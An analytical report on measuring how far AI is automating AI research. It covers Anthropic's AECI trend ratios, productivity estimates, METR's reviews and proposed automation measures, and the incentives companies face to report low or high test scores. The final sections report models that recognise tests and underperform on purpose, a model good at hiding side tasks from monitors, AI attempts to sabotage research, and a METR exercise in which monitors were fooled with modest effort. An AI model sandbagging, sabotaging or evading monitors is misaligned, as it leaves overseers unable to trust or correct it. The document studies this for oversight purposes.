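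Anthropic introduced its measure in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It adapted Epoch's method to build the AECI, its own version of the ECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Using only the models that had set a record, it divided the slope of the AECI trend after a chosen break by the slope before it, for each of three breaks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, lists the results.

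| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With a threshold of 2, the pace was just below the threshold, at it or far above it, depending on the choice of break. The highest ratio is also the least reliable, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before Mythos Preview. A slope of 67.4 points a year over two months is a gain of about 11 points. If the index overestimated that gain by three points, the ratio would fall to about 3.1. An error that large is quite possible, since few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

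Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled its pace. Based on interviews with the researchers involved, the company attributed the identifiable gains to human work. It also noted that the slope reflects help from earlier models, so it can't be used to estimate how much Mythos Preview would speed up the next ones. Several early reports credited the model with a major research contribution, but on closer inspection the contributions proved smaller.

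Anthropic's remaining argument drew on its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, because experiments also need computing power.

That calculation is open to dispute. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the fourfold figure is real, but estimates that a true fourfold acceleration of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. If the speed-up in progress equals the labour speed-up raised to a fixed power, Redwood's estimate implies that a 5.6-fold labour speed-up would double the pace of progress, while Anthropic's implies that a fourfold one would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer, because Anthropic withheld the details of its research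 advances from the public.

METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and faulted the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

By September, Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on the AECI, compared with 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. These results fit the old rate of progress from a higher starting point, but the intervals around them are about ten points wide, so the scores are weak evidence for or against a one-time jump.

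Anthropic also relied on judgement when a test disagreed with staff impressions. On CoBench, which asks models to diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful, and Anthropic suggested that its lower score might be an artefact of the test. Anthropic may be right. It also thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, which gives outsiders a specific figure to check against.

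A one-time jump soon looked less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times a few weeks later. METR's study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, then estimated 1.9 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

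The central figures don't quite support that. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, it accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The same calculation gives 1.4 to 2.4 across METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So Cotra could be right, but the index's range is too wide to be sure. Anthropic also decides how to interpret its own policy. In November its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stands against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

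Anthropic responded to the AECI in April by continuing to watch the trend. It restricted access to Mythos Preview for a different reason, the model's hacking ability. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in every attempt, so the company no longer considered that test informative. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's success at finding unknown flaws in real software. Measured ability affected this decision, but a public tracker would have shown only that another test had reached 100%.

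### Tracking automation without test scores

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and with what consequences. Benchmarks are one of the 14, but the paper argues that they aren't enough on their own, because they are tidier than real research and mostly concern software. They also show little about consequences, such as whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research.

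A major concern is the "oversight gap", the paper's term for the difference between how much human checking AI research needs and how much it gets. For example, a company might use AI to write most of its code while its engineers review less of it. No benchmark would detect this, but the company could by recording how its researchers spend their time and how many defects turn up in AI-written work after review.

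Some of the other measures use data that companies already have. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other things. Its capital share is 60%. If AI agents take on more of the research and computing costs rise to $900 million, the share rises to 69%. But a 50% rise in chip prices alone would also raise it to 69%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If more computing power also went to AI agents inside the company, and researchers spent more time directing those agents, automation would be the more likely explanation.

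They also want companies to count incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. The count would come from real work rather than the artificial conditions of a test. But it would miss attempts that nobody noticed, and a company that improved its monitoring could appear to have a growing problem.

Most of these measures would reveal automation only after it had happened. They could also miss a sudden change. If AI did everything except choose which ideas to pursue, people would still limit the pace of research. Automating that last step could speed research up enormously while barely changing the measures.

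Getting the data is harder than designing the measures. Data on a company's computing reveals its strategy, and in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining. Tracking researchers' screens raises privacy concerns. Companies define tasks and defects differently, so comparisons between them are unreliable. They might also understate automation if they feared government intervention.

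Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals. Outside organisations could run the surveys with standard methods and estimate headcount from public sources such as LinkedIn.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes open its records but can limit what is released. McCandlish defended the heavy redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to Globaia, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. That division is close to one of the 14 measures, and a government would probably have to require such figures by law.

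### What happens when a score has consequences

If a test score triggers a duty, companies have a reason to manipulate the score. Suppose a rule applied to any model that scored at least 50% on a coding test, and a company's model got 54% with its best scaffold and 46% with a simple one. The company could truthfully report 46% and avoid the rule. Companies can also avoid a limit on training compute by stopping training early, but they usually end up with a weaker model, whereas they lose nothing by reporting the lower score.

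Marketing gives companies the opposite incentive, to report high scores. A company that advertises a record score can't easily tell a regulator that its model is weak. This protects well-known benchmarks from under-reporting to some extent, but it also encourages companies to train for the test. METR found Mythos 5.1 particularly impressive at one AI research task and thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its training for similar tasks. Marketing does less to offset the incentive to report low numbers on measures that nobody advertises, such as the share of research done by AI.

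The AI Office's power to run its own evaluations is a good remedy for selective reporting, because the regulator can choose the scaffold and keep the questions private. Combining many tests also helps, since a company would have to manipulate many of them to change the total, but this works less well if the company chooses the tests, as Anthropic does for the AECI. Giving the regulator discretion to treat a high score as a reason to investigate is a partial defence. Companies then gain less from scoring just below a threshold, but they are also less certain about their duties.

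None of this prevents a model from deliberately underperforming on tests. Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, and a model that does so could mislead an independent tester as easily as its developer. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. But the company found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

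Records of real work are a better check if the monitoring behind them is sound. Chan and colleagues suggest testing the monitoring by telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's defences catch the sabotage. In a related exercise, METR (2026) had a researcher play the AI. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. That conclusion depends on companies continuing to read what their models write while they work.
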